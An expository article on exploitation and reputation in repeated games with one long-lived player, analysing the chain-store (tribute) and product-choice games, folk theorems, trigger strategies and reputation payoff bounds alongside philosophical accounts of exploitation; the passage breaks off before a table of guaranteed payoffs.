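# Reputation and exploitation in repeated games with one long-lived player

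## The setting, and what counts as exploitation in it

A repeated game models people or organisations that face the same strategic choice again and again. In one version, a single long-lived player stays for the whole game and cares about future payoffs, while a series of short-lived players each play one round and choose what is best for them in that round. Rough examples of the long-lived player are a restaurant that depends on passing travellers, a retail chain that faces a possible competitor in one town after another, and a racketeer who goes from shop to shop along a street. Later opponents learn something about how earlier ones fared, so the long-lived player's treatment of one opponent affects what it can get from the next.

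Economists have studied this model since the late 1970s, mostly to predict the long-lived player's payoff. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) states its results only in terms of the long-lived players' payoffs. How the opponents fare is a separate question, since a long-lived player can do well either by treating every opponent well or by frightening each of them into handing over what they have. The theory helps explain when each pattern can be sustained and for how long, but "exploitative" and "egalitarian" are not standard terms in it, and philosophers who write about exploitation disagree about what the word means. Both terms therefore need to be defined in terms of the game.

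### Two stage games

The stage game is the game the players play in a single round. Each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. The long-lived player's payoff comes first in every pair below.

In the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978, a short-lived player either yields or challenges. In the original story, challenging means opening a shop in a town where the chain already trades. If challenged, the long-lived player either fights, for example by starting a price war, or gives way.

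| Short-lived player | Long-lived player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | (no move) | (2, 0) |
| Challenges | Fights | (−1, −1) |
| Challenges | Gives way | (0, 1) |

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, writes *a* for the long-lived player's payoff when the opponent yields and *b* for the opponent's payoff when a challenge succeeds. He assumes that *a* is greater than 1, so a fight, which lowers the long-lived player's payoff by 1, is worthwhile if it makes even one later opponent yield. The table uses *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

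A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which every plan is a best response to the rest. Played once, the chain-store game has two obvious Nash equilibria. In the first, the opponent challenges and the long-lived player gives way. In the second, the opponent yields because the long-lived player plans to fight, and this plan doesn't lower the long-lived player's payoff because no challenge comes. But the threat to fight is not credible, because if a challenge did come, the long-lived player would get 0 by giving way and −1 by fighting, with no future rounds to make up the loss. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the plans to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories the plans would never produce.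 In a single round, only the first equilibrium meets this requirement.

The same numbers describe the payment of tribute under threat. A shopkeeper has takings worth 1 to him. If he hands them over to a racketeer, he has 0. If he refuses and the racketeer does nothing, he keeps his 1. If he refuses and the racketeer smashes his windows, he ends up at −1, and the racketeer also loses 1 because of the trouble and the risk. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models extortion in nearly this form. A long-lived extorter demands a payment from each of a series of short-lived targets and can punish those who refuse. Punishment lowers the extorter's payoff by *c* and the target's by *r*. If *c* = 1, *r* = 2, the payment is 1, and compliance also brings the extorter a favour worth 1 at no loss to the target, then adding 1 to all the target's payoffs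 gives the chain-store game above. The addition changes nobody's choices. The main differences are that the paper's extorter also chooses how much to demand, and that a few of the targets refuse whatever the offer.

In the product-choice game, a firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer who can't see that choice decides whether to trust the firm.

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
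|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |
| **Low effort** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, describes the customer's choice as one between a high-priced and a low-priced product, so a customer who "does not trust" still buys the cheaper one. Low effort earns the firm 1 more whatever the customer does. A customer who foresees this does not trust, and (1, 1) is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, although both sides would prefer (2, 3). Trust is a best response whenever the firm makes high effort with a probability *p* of at least one half, because trusting yields 3*p* on average and not trusting yields 1 + *p*.

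### What repetition adds

Over many rounds the long-lived player's payoff is a discounted average,

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀, u₁ and so on are its payoffs in successive rounds and δ, the discount factor, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A patient player has δ near 1. The factor (1 − δ) in front keeps the total on the scale of a single round, so that a player who gets 2 every time has a discounted average of exactly 2.

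With a future at stake, the empty threat in the chain-store game can become a real one. Suppose opponents yield for as long as the long-lived player has never let a challenge pass, and all challenge once it has. If someone does challenge, fighting costs 1 now and preserves a payoff of 2 in every later round, for a discounted average of −(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3δ − 1. Giving way brings 0 now and 0 ever after. Fighting is therefore the better reply when δ is at least 1/3, and the payment of tribute is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. (This relies on there being no known last round. If everyone knows which opponent is the last, the threat fails there, then in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

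A similar calculation shows when honest trade can be sustained. Suppose customers trust the firm until its first low effort and never afterwards. A firm that keeps its effort high gets 2 in each round. A firm that cheats gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 3 − 2δ. The firm therefore does at least as well by staying honest when δ is at least 1/2, which is also the threshold Mailath gives.

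A player's minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold that player when the player foresees their actions and replies as well as possible. A long-lived player's minmax payoff can be higher against short-lived opponents, because they will not hurt themselves today to carry out a punishment that helps somebody else tomorrow. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a game in which one of the opponent's three actions would push the long-lived player down to −2. That action is always worse for the opponent than the alternatives, so no short-lived player takes it, and the long-lived player's minmax payoff is 0 instead of the −2 it would be against a long-lived opponent. This restriction helps a long-lived player who wants to exploit a series of short-lived ones, since each of them can threaten only what would suit them anyway. The minmax payoff is 0 in the chain-store game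 and 1 in the product-choice game, for both the long-lived player and the short-lived players.

The Stackelberg action is the action to which the long-lived player would most like to bind itself in public. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934 on markets with a leader and a follower. Formally, it is the action a₁ that maximises

min u₁(a₁, a₂), taken over the opponent's best responses a₂ to a₁,

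where the minimum means that if an opponent has several equally good replies, the long-lived player counts on the least convenient. The value reached is the Stackelberg payoff. In the chain-store game the Stackelberg action is to fight, since an opponent who is sure of a fight yields, and it earns 2. In the product-choice game it is high effort, and it also earns 2.

The firm could do better still by committing to randomise. If it bound itself to high effort just over half the time, customers would still trust it, and as Mailath calculates, its payoff would approach 5/2. The firm gains because it has to keep its promise every round, so promising high effort less often lets it exert high effort less often. A racketeer gains nothing from randomising. A threat to fight just over half of all challenges would be enough to make shopkeepers yield, but the payoff would stay at 2, because when shopkeepers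 yield there are no challenges to fight.

### Exploitation against a benchmark

A fair benchmark is a pair of payoffs, one for the long-lived player and one for the short-lived players. In an *exploitative equilibrium*, the long-lived player gets more than its benchmark payoff and the short-lived players get less than theirs, close to the lowest payoff the long-lived player can hold them to while they still yield or trust. In an *egalitarian equilibrium*, the short-lived players get about their benchmark payoff. Both definitions depend on the choice of benchmark, so anyone who uses these terms has to say which pair of payoffs they mean.

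In the tribute reading of the chain-store game, the benchmark is (0, 1), where the racketeer leaves the shopkeeper alone. Tribute yields (2, 0), which is exploitation by threat because it puts the racketeer well above the benchmark and the shopkeeper at the floor.

For the product-choice game, the benchmark is (2, 3), the payoffs to the firm and the customer when the customer trusts the firm and the firm doesn't cheat. A firm that cheats a little under half of its customers earns about 2.5 and leaves them an average of about 1.5, which is roughly the lowest expected payoff at which they will still trust it. This is exploitation by breach of trust. Whether a firm can reach that point in equilibrium depends on what customers observe, since a firm that randomises in private is tempted to cheat more. Slightly more than half the customers get the full 3 and the rest get nothing. In equilibrium,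 each customer knows the odds and buys anyway, without knowing which group they will be in.

*Withdrawal* is an equilibrium in which the short-lived players refuse to trust. In the product-choice game it gives (1, 1) in every round. The firm exploits nobody, but compared with honest trade, the firm gets 1 less and the customer 2 less. With these payoffs, customers who refuse to trust are also worse off than customers of the half-honest firm, who get 1.5 on average. Withdrawal has no counterpart in the tribute game, because a racketeer can threaten people who want nothing to do with him.

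*Exploitation* (Vrousalis 2017) gives an example in which the choice of benchmark determines whether a worker has gained or lost. Two people live off common land and have 5 each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other on a sweatshop contract, which leaves the encloser with 100 and the worker with 6. An equal division of the same output would have given them 53 each. The worker is 1 better off than on the common land but 47 worse off than under equal division.

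Three candidate benchmarks for the product-choice game give three different verdicts on cheating.

| Benchmark | Firm | Customer | Share of customers the firm can cheat without crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 1 | just under half, the most that trust allows |
| Equal gains over no deal | 2.25 | 2.25 | one quarter |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2 | 3 | none |

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Honest trade gives gains of 1 and 2, with a product of 2. Cheating a quarter of the customers gives 1.25 each and a product of about 1.56, and cheating half of them lowers the product to 0.75. Each player's payoff units are arbitrary, so doubling all the customer's payoffs changes nobody's behaviour. It would change which division counts as equal, but the Nash solution would still pick the same outcome. That is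 a reason to prefer (2, 3) to equal gains, though hardly a decisive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) objects that the solution takes the starting point as given. A traveller who has to sell her phone because a burglar emptied her hotel room will accept a low price, and the price under the Nash solution falls too. A customer whose only alternative to trusting the firm is bad because of some earlier wrong would be in the same position.

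The two benchmarks used here also differ in kind. In the tribute game the benchmark is no dealings at all, and in the product-choice game it is a fair deal. I think the difference is defensible, because the racketeer provides nothing that could have a fair or unfair price.

### A racket, a monopolist and a man in a pit

A protection racket is the clearest case of exploitation by threat. Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, model businesses that pay the Mafia because they fear its ability to punish, which is essentially the chain-store game. The racket also meets economist John Roemer's test for exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to feudal lords. Under this test, a relationship is exploitative if the stronger group dominates the weaker, and if the weaker group would be better off and the stronger group worse off were the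 weaker group to withdraw with what it already owns. If shopkeepers could withdraw, their payoff would rise from 0 to 1, and the racketeer's would fall from 2 to 0.

The test assumes that the protection is worthless. If the racketeer really does keep thieves away, and this is worth more than 1 to the shopkeeper, then the shopkeeper is better off paying than having no protector. The racketeer then looks more like an expensive security firm. The benchmark (0, 1) no longer fits, and the right question is what a fair price for the service would be.

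Vrousalis would raise a different objection. He holds that a robber with a gun does not exploit his victim merely by robbing him. On that view, a racket may be only extortion. A reader who agrees can replace "exploitation" with "extortion" in the tribute game without changing any payoff or equilibrium.

The monopolist is harder to classify because the answer depends on the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who gains $10 an hour from the labour of a worker who needs $2 to subsist and has nowhere else to go. A wage of $3 gives the employer $7 of the $8 surplus and the worker $1. This arrangement fits the definition of exploitation if the baseline is an equal split, which would be a wage of $6, but not if the baseline is no deal at all, since both sides gain from the deal.

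The employer breaks no promises and damages no property, but the situation has the same structure as the chain-store game. If a worker holds out for $6, the employer can concede and keep $4, or refuse and get nothing that day. If one concession would lead every later worker to ask for $6, refusing is worthwhile when 7δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 4/7. The employer therefore also relies on a threat, but only to withhold the deal, whereas the racketeer threatens to leave people worse off than if he had never called.

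Equal division is not a reliable benchmark for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone willing to sell her water at $1,000 a bottle. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so she would be the exploiter under a rule of equal shares. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposes a different standard, the price the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market without special pressure or lopsided information. The seller exploits the hiker by that standard, and most people would agree. But the standard has trouble with innocent kinds of pressure. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and nothing seems wrong with that.

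In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to read short descriptions of mug sales and rate how exploitative each sale was from 0 to 100. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public to unequal outcomes, but the groups largely agreed. These results give some support to a definition that considers both how the long-lived player holds down its opponents' payoffs and how the gains are divided, and to treating exploitation as a matter of degree. However, the descriptions covered only single sales, and people may judge a long-lived player's settled policy differently.

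The last case is a deal that clearly helps the weaker party. In Vrousalis's version, A finds B in a pit and could get B out at little cost, but offers to do so only for a million euros or B's signature on a sweatshop contract. B signs and is better off. Vrousalis regards this as exploitation if anything is. According to a well-known argument, though, A does nothing wrong in cases like this, because a consensual and mutually beneficial deal cannot be worse than no deal when the stronger party has a right to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt this principle. The argument is weakest for the pit itself, because most people think that A has a duty to help B. It is stronger when applied to an employer who had no duty to hire anybody.

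Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to consent. He grants that an unfair division counts against a deal morally, but argues that valid consent overrides this, much as consent distinguishes a boxing match from an assault. He thinks exploitation is wrongful only when something invalidates the consent, and that in many standard examples nothing does. If he is right, the tribute game and the product-choice game deserve different moral verdicts, because shopkeepers pay under coercion, while customers who buy knowing that a firm cheats two times in five may have consented to the gamble.

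The definition describes a pattern of payoffs and the means that sustain it, and leaves open whether an exploitative equilibrium is wrong. One limitation is that it ignores how the victims became vulnerable, which some philosophers, including Hillel Steiner, consider decisive. On Steiner's account, low pay is exploitative only if some earlier injustice explains it. A stage game has no earlier history, so a reader who agrees with him would have to account for any earlier injustice in the benchmark.

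### Four senses of "stable"

People who ask whether exploitation is stable may mean any of four things, and an arrangement can be stable in one sense but not in another.

The most basic requirement is that no one gains by deviating, which subgame-perfect equilibrium guarantees. This requirement is weak. For a long-lived player with δ of at least 1/2, tribute and honest trade both satisfy it in their respective games. So do withdrawal and the outcome in which every shopkeeper refuses and the racketeer never punishes them.

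A more demanding sense is survival when a little doubt about types is added to the game. Suppose customers think there is a small probability that the firm is a commitment type, a player who follows a fixed rule whatever happens, and that its rule is always to make high effort. Mailath shows that permanent withdrawal is then no longer an equilibrium if the firm is patient enough, because the firm could win customers over by imitating that type. A suspicion that the firm may be capable only of low effort has no such effect, and Wolitzky makes the same point about a chain store that might be bound always to give way.

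Whether exploitation survives as opponents learn is a question about the long run. Opponents' doubt about the long-lived player may shape behaviour for years and still fade as evidence accumulates. Wolitzky stresses that the long run is easily confused with the horizon that matters for a patient player's payoff. The player's discounted average payoff depends mostly on an initial stretch of rounds, which may be very long, and play after that stretch can look quite different. A firm can therefore earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff, as measured from the start, even if its customers eventually work out what kind of firm it is.

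The remaining sense comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations whose members mostly stick to what has worked but occasionally do something else at random. For example, a shopkeeper might refuse to pay for no good reason, or a racketeer might forget to collect. A convention is stochastically stable if the population follows it almost all the time when such departures are very rare. An equilibrium can withstand any single departure and still fail this test. Given enough time, a run of departures will push the population out of any convention, so stability depends on how many departures it takes to upset the convention compared with how many it takes to restore it.

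## The folk theorem with one long-lived player

Folk theorems describe the payoffs that patient players can reach in equilibrium when they repeat a stage game without end. Game theorists knew the first such result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, which explains the name. In the ordinary version every player is long-lived. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for subgame-perfect equilibrium. With two players, take any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minmax payoff. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium yields that pair. (With more players the result needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward each punisher separately.)

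The players follow an agreed pattern of actions. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain, and then the punishment ends. Punishing can lower a player's own payoff, so the others also punish any player who fails to do it.

Suppose a single customer played the product-choice game with the firm forever. The firm could cheat her in almost two rounds out of three and earn nearly 2.67 on average. She would trust it in every round and average barely more than her minmax payoff of 1. She would accept rounds in which she knew the firm would cheat, because if she refused, she would lose the honest rounds too.

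### Opponents with no tomorrow

A customer who plays only once would refuse to trust the firm in rounds when it is sure to cheat, because trusting it would give her 0 instead of the 1 she gets by refusing, and later honest rounds would benefit other people. Fudenberg and colleagues build their version of the theorem on this constraint. In every round of every equilibrium, each short-lived player's action is a best response to what that player expects in that round, so no promise about later rounds can make a short-lived player accept an expected loss.

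The order of moves therefore matters more than it does between long-lived players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or cheat. Cheating gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If the short-lived player moves first, the long-lived player can answer cheating with cheating in the same round, so the short-lived player has a selfish reason to cooperate. The long-lived player then cooperates to protect its future payoffs. If the two move at once, or the short-lived player moves second, nothing deters the short-lived player from cheating, so the long-lived player cheats too. Two patient long-lived players could cooperate whatever the order.

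To state the theorem, write α₁ for a mixed action of the long-lived player, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each of its actions, and α₂ for a mixed action of the opponent. Let *B* be the set of pairs (α₁, α₂) in which α₂ is a best response to α₁. The long-lived player's lowest equilibrium payoff is

min over (α₁, α₂) in *B* of [ max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, α₂) ],

which is the minmax payoff with the opponent limited to actions that are a best response to something. The highest payoff depends on what later opponents can observe. If they can check the probabilities themselves, for instance by inspecting the dice afterwards, it is

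max over (α₁, α₂) in *B* of u₁(α₁, α₂).

If they see only the action that the long-lived player actually took, it is

max over (α₁, α₂) in *B* of [ min over the actions a₁ that α₁ uses of u₁(a₁, α₂) ].

The calculation then counts only the long-lived player's payoff from the worst of the actions it mixes between. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient player can get any payoff between the lowest and the relevant highest one, but cannot get a payoff outside that range, however patient it is.

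Holding the long-lived player to its lowest payoff can require its cooperation, because short-lived opponents punish only when it is in their own interest. In one of the paper's examples, opponents choose the punishing action only if the long-lived player makes a particular bad move at least half the time. While doing this, the long-lived player averages −1/2 or less, which is below its minmax payoff of 0. It accepts this because it earns more in later rounds. The two games used here are simpler, since the worst punishment in both is the single-round equilibrium.

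### Why hidden odds lower the ceiling

In the product-choice game, the firm's lowest equilibrium payoff is its minmax payoff of 1. Its highest is 2.5 if customers can verify the probability that it chooses high effort, and it earns this by setting that probability to one half. If customers see only past effort, the highest is 2.

The argument for the lower figure takes a few lines. Call the firm's best equilibrium payoff *v*. Customers trust the firm only if it makes high effort with a probability of at least one half, so in any round in which it might win their trust, the firm must be willing to make high effort. High effort earns it at most 2 in that round, and nothing that follows can be worth more than *v*. So

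*v* ≤ (1 − δ)·2 + δ*v*,

which gives *v* ≤ 2. (A first round without trust earns at most 1 and gives a lower bound still.) The firm does get 3 whenever it cheats a trusting customer. But if cheating brought no later loss, it would cheat every time, and customers would stop trusting it. Later customers have to withhold enough trust to cancel the gain.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the loss with a game in which the long-lived player could earn 3 if opponents could see the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, but can earn only 2 if they can't. When the opponent gives the reply the player prefers, one action earns the player 4 and the other earns it 2. The opponent gives that reply only when unsure which action is coming, so the player must randomise, and it will do so only if the action that earns 4 also brings a later penalty. With δ = 0.9, their construction has opponents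 switch, with probability 1/9 after each 4, to a punishment that holds the player to 0 forever. The punishment therefore begins eventually, even if the player never deviates from its equilibrium strategy.

Unobserved randomisation probabilities don't cause this problem when every player is long-lived. Players then need to randomise only while punishing someone, and Fudenberg and Maskin show how to adjust later payoffs so that a punisher is indifferent between the actions they randomise over.

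The ceiling also rises if the firm gives equal weight to all rounds. Customers could keep a running average of its earnings, trust it while the average is at or below 2.5, and refuse while it is above. Luck averages out over infinitely many rounds, so the firm could average 2.5 and could gain nothing by cheating more often. But this works only if a finite number of bad rounds doesn't affect the firm's payoff, so a firm with δ = 0.999 still can't earn more than 2.

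### Trigger strategies in the two games

Trigger strategies prescribe one pattern of play until somebody departs from it, and a worse pattern afterwards. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no player gains by departing from their strategy once and then returning to it.

The honest-trade equilibrium of the product-choice game passes the test when δ is at least 1/2, the threshold already found for a firm with a clean record. A customer who sees a clean record gets 3 by trusting and 2 by refusing. Once the firm has cheated, customers never trust it again, so high effort would lower its payoff by 1 without winning any of them back. A customer who did trust it would get 0 instead of 1. Withdrawal from the start passes the same test for any δ.

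According to Mailath, every payoff from 1 to 2 is an equilibrium payoff for the firm when δ is at least 1/2. For example, the firm expects 1.5 if a public coin toss before the first round decides between honest trade forever and withdrawal forever. If nobody randomises in private, the players need public randomisation of this kind to reach every payoff in the range when δ is near 1/2, but when δ is at least 2/3 they can reach any of them just by timing the honest rounds.

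The firm's payoff alone doesn't determine how customers fare. Mailath mentions an equilibrium in which the firm makes high effort with probability one half after every history. Customers are then indifferent between trusting and refusing, so they are willing to base their trust on the firm's past effort. Suppose the first customer trusts the firm, and each later customer trusts it for certain after high effort and with probability 1 − 1/(2δ) after low effort, which is 3/8 when δ = 0.8. The firm's expected loss from reduced trust then equals its gain from cheating, so it is willing to randomize. It earns 2, the same as under honest trade, because the rounds in which customers refuse cancel out the extra profit from cheating. Customers expect 1.5 instead of 3.

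In the chain-store game, *a* is again the long-lived player's payoff when an opponent yields, and *b* the opponent's payoff from a successful challenge. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, work out the infinitely repeated version in an appendix. In the deterrence equilibrium, as in the tribute example, opponents yield until the long-lived player first gives way, and then all challenge. With a clean record, an opponent gets 0 by yielding and −1 by challenging. If someone challenges anyway, the long-lived player gets 0 by giving way, and by fighting it gets

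−(1 − δ) + δ*a*,

which is at least 0 when δ ≥ 1/(1 + *a*). After it has once given way, each opponent gets *b* by challenging, and a fight would cost the long-lived player 1 and deter no one. With *a* = 2 the threshold is the 1/3 found for the racketeer. If a compliant shopkeeper is worth 9 to him, it falls to 1/10.

In the opposite equilibrium every opponent challenges and the long-lived player always gives way. An opponent who yielded would lose *b*. A long-lived player who fought would lose 1 without deterring later opponents, who challenge regardless of what happened before. This is an equilibrium for every δ, so when δ is at least 1/(1 + *a*), permanent deterrence and permanent surrender are both equilibria.

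The thresholds in the two games have the same form. If the long-lived player gives up *c* in the current round by sticking to the plan and would lose *l* in every later round by departing from it, the plan holds when δ ≥ *c*/(*c* + *l*). Both the firm and the racketeer have *c* = 1, but *l* is 1 for the firm and *a* for the racketeer. Tribute takes less patience than honesty here only because *l* is larger for the racketeer under the chosen numbers.

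Milgrom and Roberts also find uncountably many equilibria between these extremes. For example, the long-lived player can give way to every tenth opponent and threaten all the others, provided that any departure from the pattern leads all later opponents to challenge. With *a* = 2, a racketeer with δ of at least 0.58 can collect from every second shop.

| Game | Equilibrium | Long-lived player | Short-lived players | Smallest δ |
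|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribute | Every shop pays | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Tribute | Every second shop pays | about 1 if patient | 0 and 1 by turns | 0.58 |
| Tribute | No shop pays | 0 | 1 | any |
| Product choice | Honest trade | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Product choice | Effort by private coin toss | 2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Product choice | Withdrawal | 1 | 1 | any |

Patience therefore permits both exploitation and fairness. A racketeer with δ = 0.9 may collect from everyone or from no one, and the payoffs don't determine which. Exploitation by breach of trust is harder to sustain. None of the product-choice equilibria in the table is exploitative relative to the benchmark of (2, 3), because the firm never gets more than 2. It could earn 2.5 at its customers' expense if they could verify the probabilities with which it randomizes.

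### When customers see only the results

Customers can see whether a meal was good, but not how much effort the firm put into it. Suppose a good meal follows high effort with probability *p* and low effort with a smaller probability *q*, and later customers know only how earlier meals turned out. Even a firm that always exerts high effort will now sometimes serve a bad meal. If customers ignored bad meals, the firm would stop trying, so they have to punish it for bad meals even though it may have worked hard.

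Let *v* be the firm's best payoff and *w* what it can expect after a bad meal. High effort costs it 1 this round and raises the chance of a good meal by *p* − *q*, so it is worthwhile only if

δ(*p* − *q*)(*v* − *w*) ≥ 1 − δ.

An honest firm still serves a bad meal with probability 1 − *p*, and then loses *v* − *w*. If customers make that loss just large enough to keep the firm honest, its payoff comes to

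2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*),

which is the bound that Mailath gives. The discount factor has dropped out. A more patient firm needs a smaller punishment relative to its whole future, but it also counts more of the rounds in which punishment might strike. If the bound is below 1, customers never trust the firm and it gets 1 from withdrawal, so its best payoff is the larger of 1 and the bound.

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, a sufficiently patient firm can earn 1.75. With δ = 0.9, it can do so if customers desert it forever with probability 0.37 after each bad meal. An always honest restaurant would then lose its customers after 27 rounds on average. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, so trust collapses and the firm earns 1. Low effort still produces a good meal half the time in both cases, but honest kitchens now fail three times as often, and each failure is weaker evidence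 of low effort. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give a boundary case, *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/3, in which low effort in every round is the only equilibrium outcome at any level of patience.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, prove more generally that when every signal can follow every action, noise lowers the long-lived player's best payoff unless the player can get that payoff from an action that is its best response in the round. They add that the loss generally vanishes as the signals become accurate, as it does here when *p* approaches 1.

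The exception matters for the racketeer because he doesn't have to fight as long as shopkeepers pay, so there are no fights for anyone to misreport. Suppose later shopkeepers hear that he fought with probability *p* if he did fight and *q* if he gave way. The calculation for the deterrence equilibrium then gives a threshold for δ of 1/(1 + (*p* − *q*)*a*), and his payoff stays at *a*. With *a* = 2, *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, tribute is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.71, whereas the same noise rules out honest trade however patient the firm is. The racketeer's advantage shrinks if some shopkeepers occasionally refuse by mistake, because he then has to fight, and false rumours that he gave way can end the racket.

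### Reputation as a name for an equilibrium

People often describe these trigger strategies in terms of reputation. The honest firm "has a reputation" for good service and loses it the first time it cheats. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach. It names one equilibrium but adds nothing to the analysis, because past conduct is linked to expected conduct in some equilibria and not in others.

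The difficulty is that the game after any history is identical to the original game. However often the firm has made high effort, customers have learned nothing about it that gives them more reason to expect high effort than they had in the first round. They expect it only because it is part of the equilibrium being played. In the equilibrium where the racketeer always gives way, he could fight a thousand challengers in a row and the next shopkeeper would still expect him to back down. The model contains no fact about the racketeer that those fights could have revealed, although most people would find the shopkeeper foolish.

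Milgrom and Roberts conclude that subgame-perfect equilibrium "lacks any effective predictive power" in the endless chain-store game. They add that in the game's pure-strategy equilibria, where nobody randomises, the long-lived player never fights, so the model can't explain the price wars that seem to occur in real markets.

Fudenberg and colleagues don't predict which equilibrium players will reach, but they suggest the long-lived player's favourite as a natural candidate. In the tribute game, that is the equilibrium with tribute. In the product-choice game, the suggestion doesn't settle how customers fare, because the firm earns 2 both from honest trade and from choosing its effort by a private coin toss. We have better reason to expect the long-lived player to earn a high payoff when opponents are unsure of its type and can learn about it from past play. According to Manea's (2016) summary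 in *Reputation*, the folk theorem fails once opponents think the long-lived player might be of a type that always takes its Stackelberg action.

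## Reputation as a belief about type, and the payoff it guarantees

In models of reputation, the long-lived player privately learns its type before the first round. It is probably the normal type, with the payoffs in the tables above, but it may be a commitment type, bound to a fixed rule. The short-lived players start with a prior probability for each type and revise it by Bayes' rule as they see how earlier rounds went. A racketeer's reputation for fighting is the probability that shopkeepers currently assign to his being the type that always fights.

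Even slight doubt about the racketeer's type can eliminate the equilibrium in which every shopkeeper refuses and the racketeer always gives way. Suppose shopkeepers think there is a 1% chance that the racketeer is the committed type, who always fights, and expect the normal type never to fight. If a normal racketeer fought the first refusal, everyone would conclude that he was the committed type, and every later shopkeeper would pay. Fighting would then be worthwhile for δ above 1/3, as in the tribute equilibrium, so the shopkeepers' expectation about the normal type would be wrong.

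That argument rules out only one equilibrium. A normal racketeer might instead fight only some of the time. Each fight would then be weaker evidence that he was committed, and shopkeepers might keep refusing for longer.

### The theorem and its proof

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved that such mixing makes little difference to a patient player. The result assumes that the two sides move simultaneously in the stage game, that later opponents see all earlier play, and that the prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the type that always takes the Stackelberg action. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, a sufficiently patient normal type earns at least *u*\* − ε in every Nash equilibrium, where *u*\* is the Stackelberg payoff.

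The proof sets a lower bound on what the normal type would earn by taking the Stackelberg action in every round. No equilibrium can give a player less than it could get by switching to another plan, so the normal type earns at least this much in every equilibrium. This makes it unnecessary to work out what the players do in equilibrium.

Wolitzky sets the argument out as a count of surprises. Let μ be the long-lived player's reputation before some round, and let φ be the probability with which the opponent expects the Stackelberg action in that round, allowing for all types. The commitment type takes that action for certain. By Bayes' rule, a player who takes it therefore has a reputation of

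μ/φ

afterwards. If the opponent fully expected the action, φ is 1 and the reputation stays where it was. If the opponent thought it no more likely than not, the reputation at least doubles.

For some *q* below 1, every opponent who expects the Stackelberg action with probability above *q* plays a best response to it. In the chain-store game with *b* = 1, an opponent who challenges gets −1 with probability φ and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 2φ, and one who yields gets 0. Opponents therefore challenge only when φ is 1/2 or less, so *q* = 1/2.

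Each time an opponent fails to give a best response and the long-lived player takes the Stackelberg action anyway, its reputation grows by a factor of at least 1/*q*. As long as the player keeps to the action its reputation never falls, and a probability can't exceed 1. If the prior is μ₀, the number of such surprises *k* must satisfy μ₀/*q*ᵏ ≤ 1, or

*k* ≤ log μ₀ / log *q*.

In all other rounds the player gets at least *u*\*. The bound on *k* does not depend on the discount factor δ or the equilibrium, so as δ approaches 1, the weight of the surprises in the average goes to zero and the payoff approaches *u*\*.

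A player who copies the commitment type produces only histories that the commitment type could have produced. Opponents assigned those histories positive probability from the start, so Bayes' rule always determines what they believe. The theorem therefore covers all Nash equilibria and needs no assumption about how opponents interpret events they had thought impossible.

### Six challenges

With a prior of 1% and *q* = 1/2, log μ₀ / log *q* is about 6.64, so at most six shopkeepers refuse a racketeer who always fights. After six refusals and six fights, his reputation has risen from 1% to at least 64%, so the next shopkeeper expects a fight with at least that probability and pays.

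The refusals can come at any time, but the worst case for a player who discounts the future is that they all come first. With *a* = 2, the racketeer then gets −1 for six rounds and 2 in every later round, for an average of

−(1 − δ⁶) + 2δ⁶ = 3δ⁶ − 1.

At δ = 0.99 this guarantees him about 1.82 out of a possible 2. At δ = 0.5 the formula gives −0.95, which is useless because he can get at least 0 by never fighting. The guarantee rises above 0 only when δ exceeds about 0.83. The surrender equilibrium fails at δ = 0.5, which suggests that a less patient racketeer may still profit from his reputation, but we can't establish how much by counting surprises.

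The same calculation for other priors gives these guaranteed averages:

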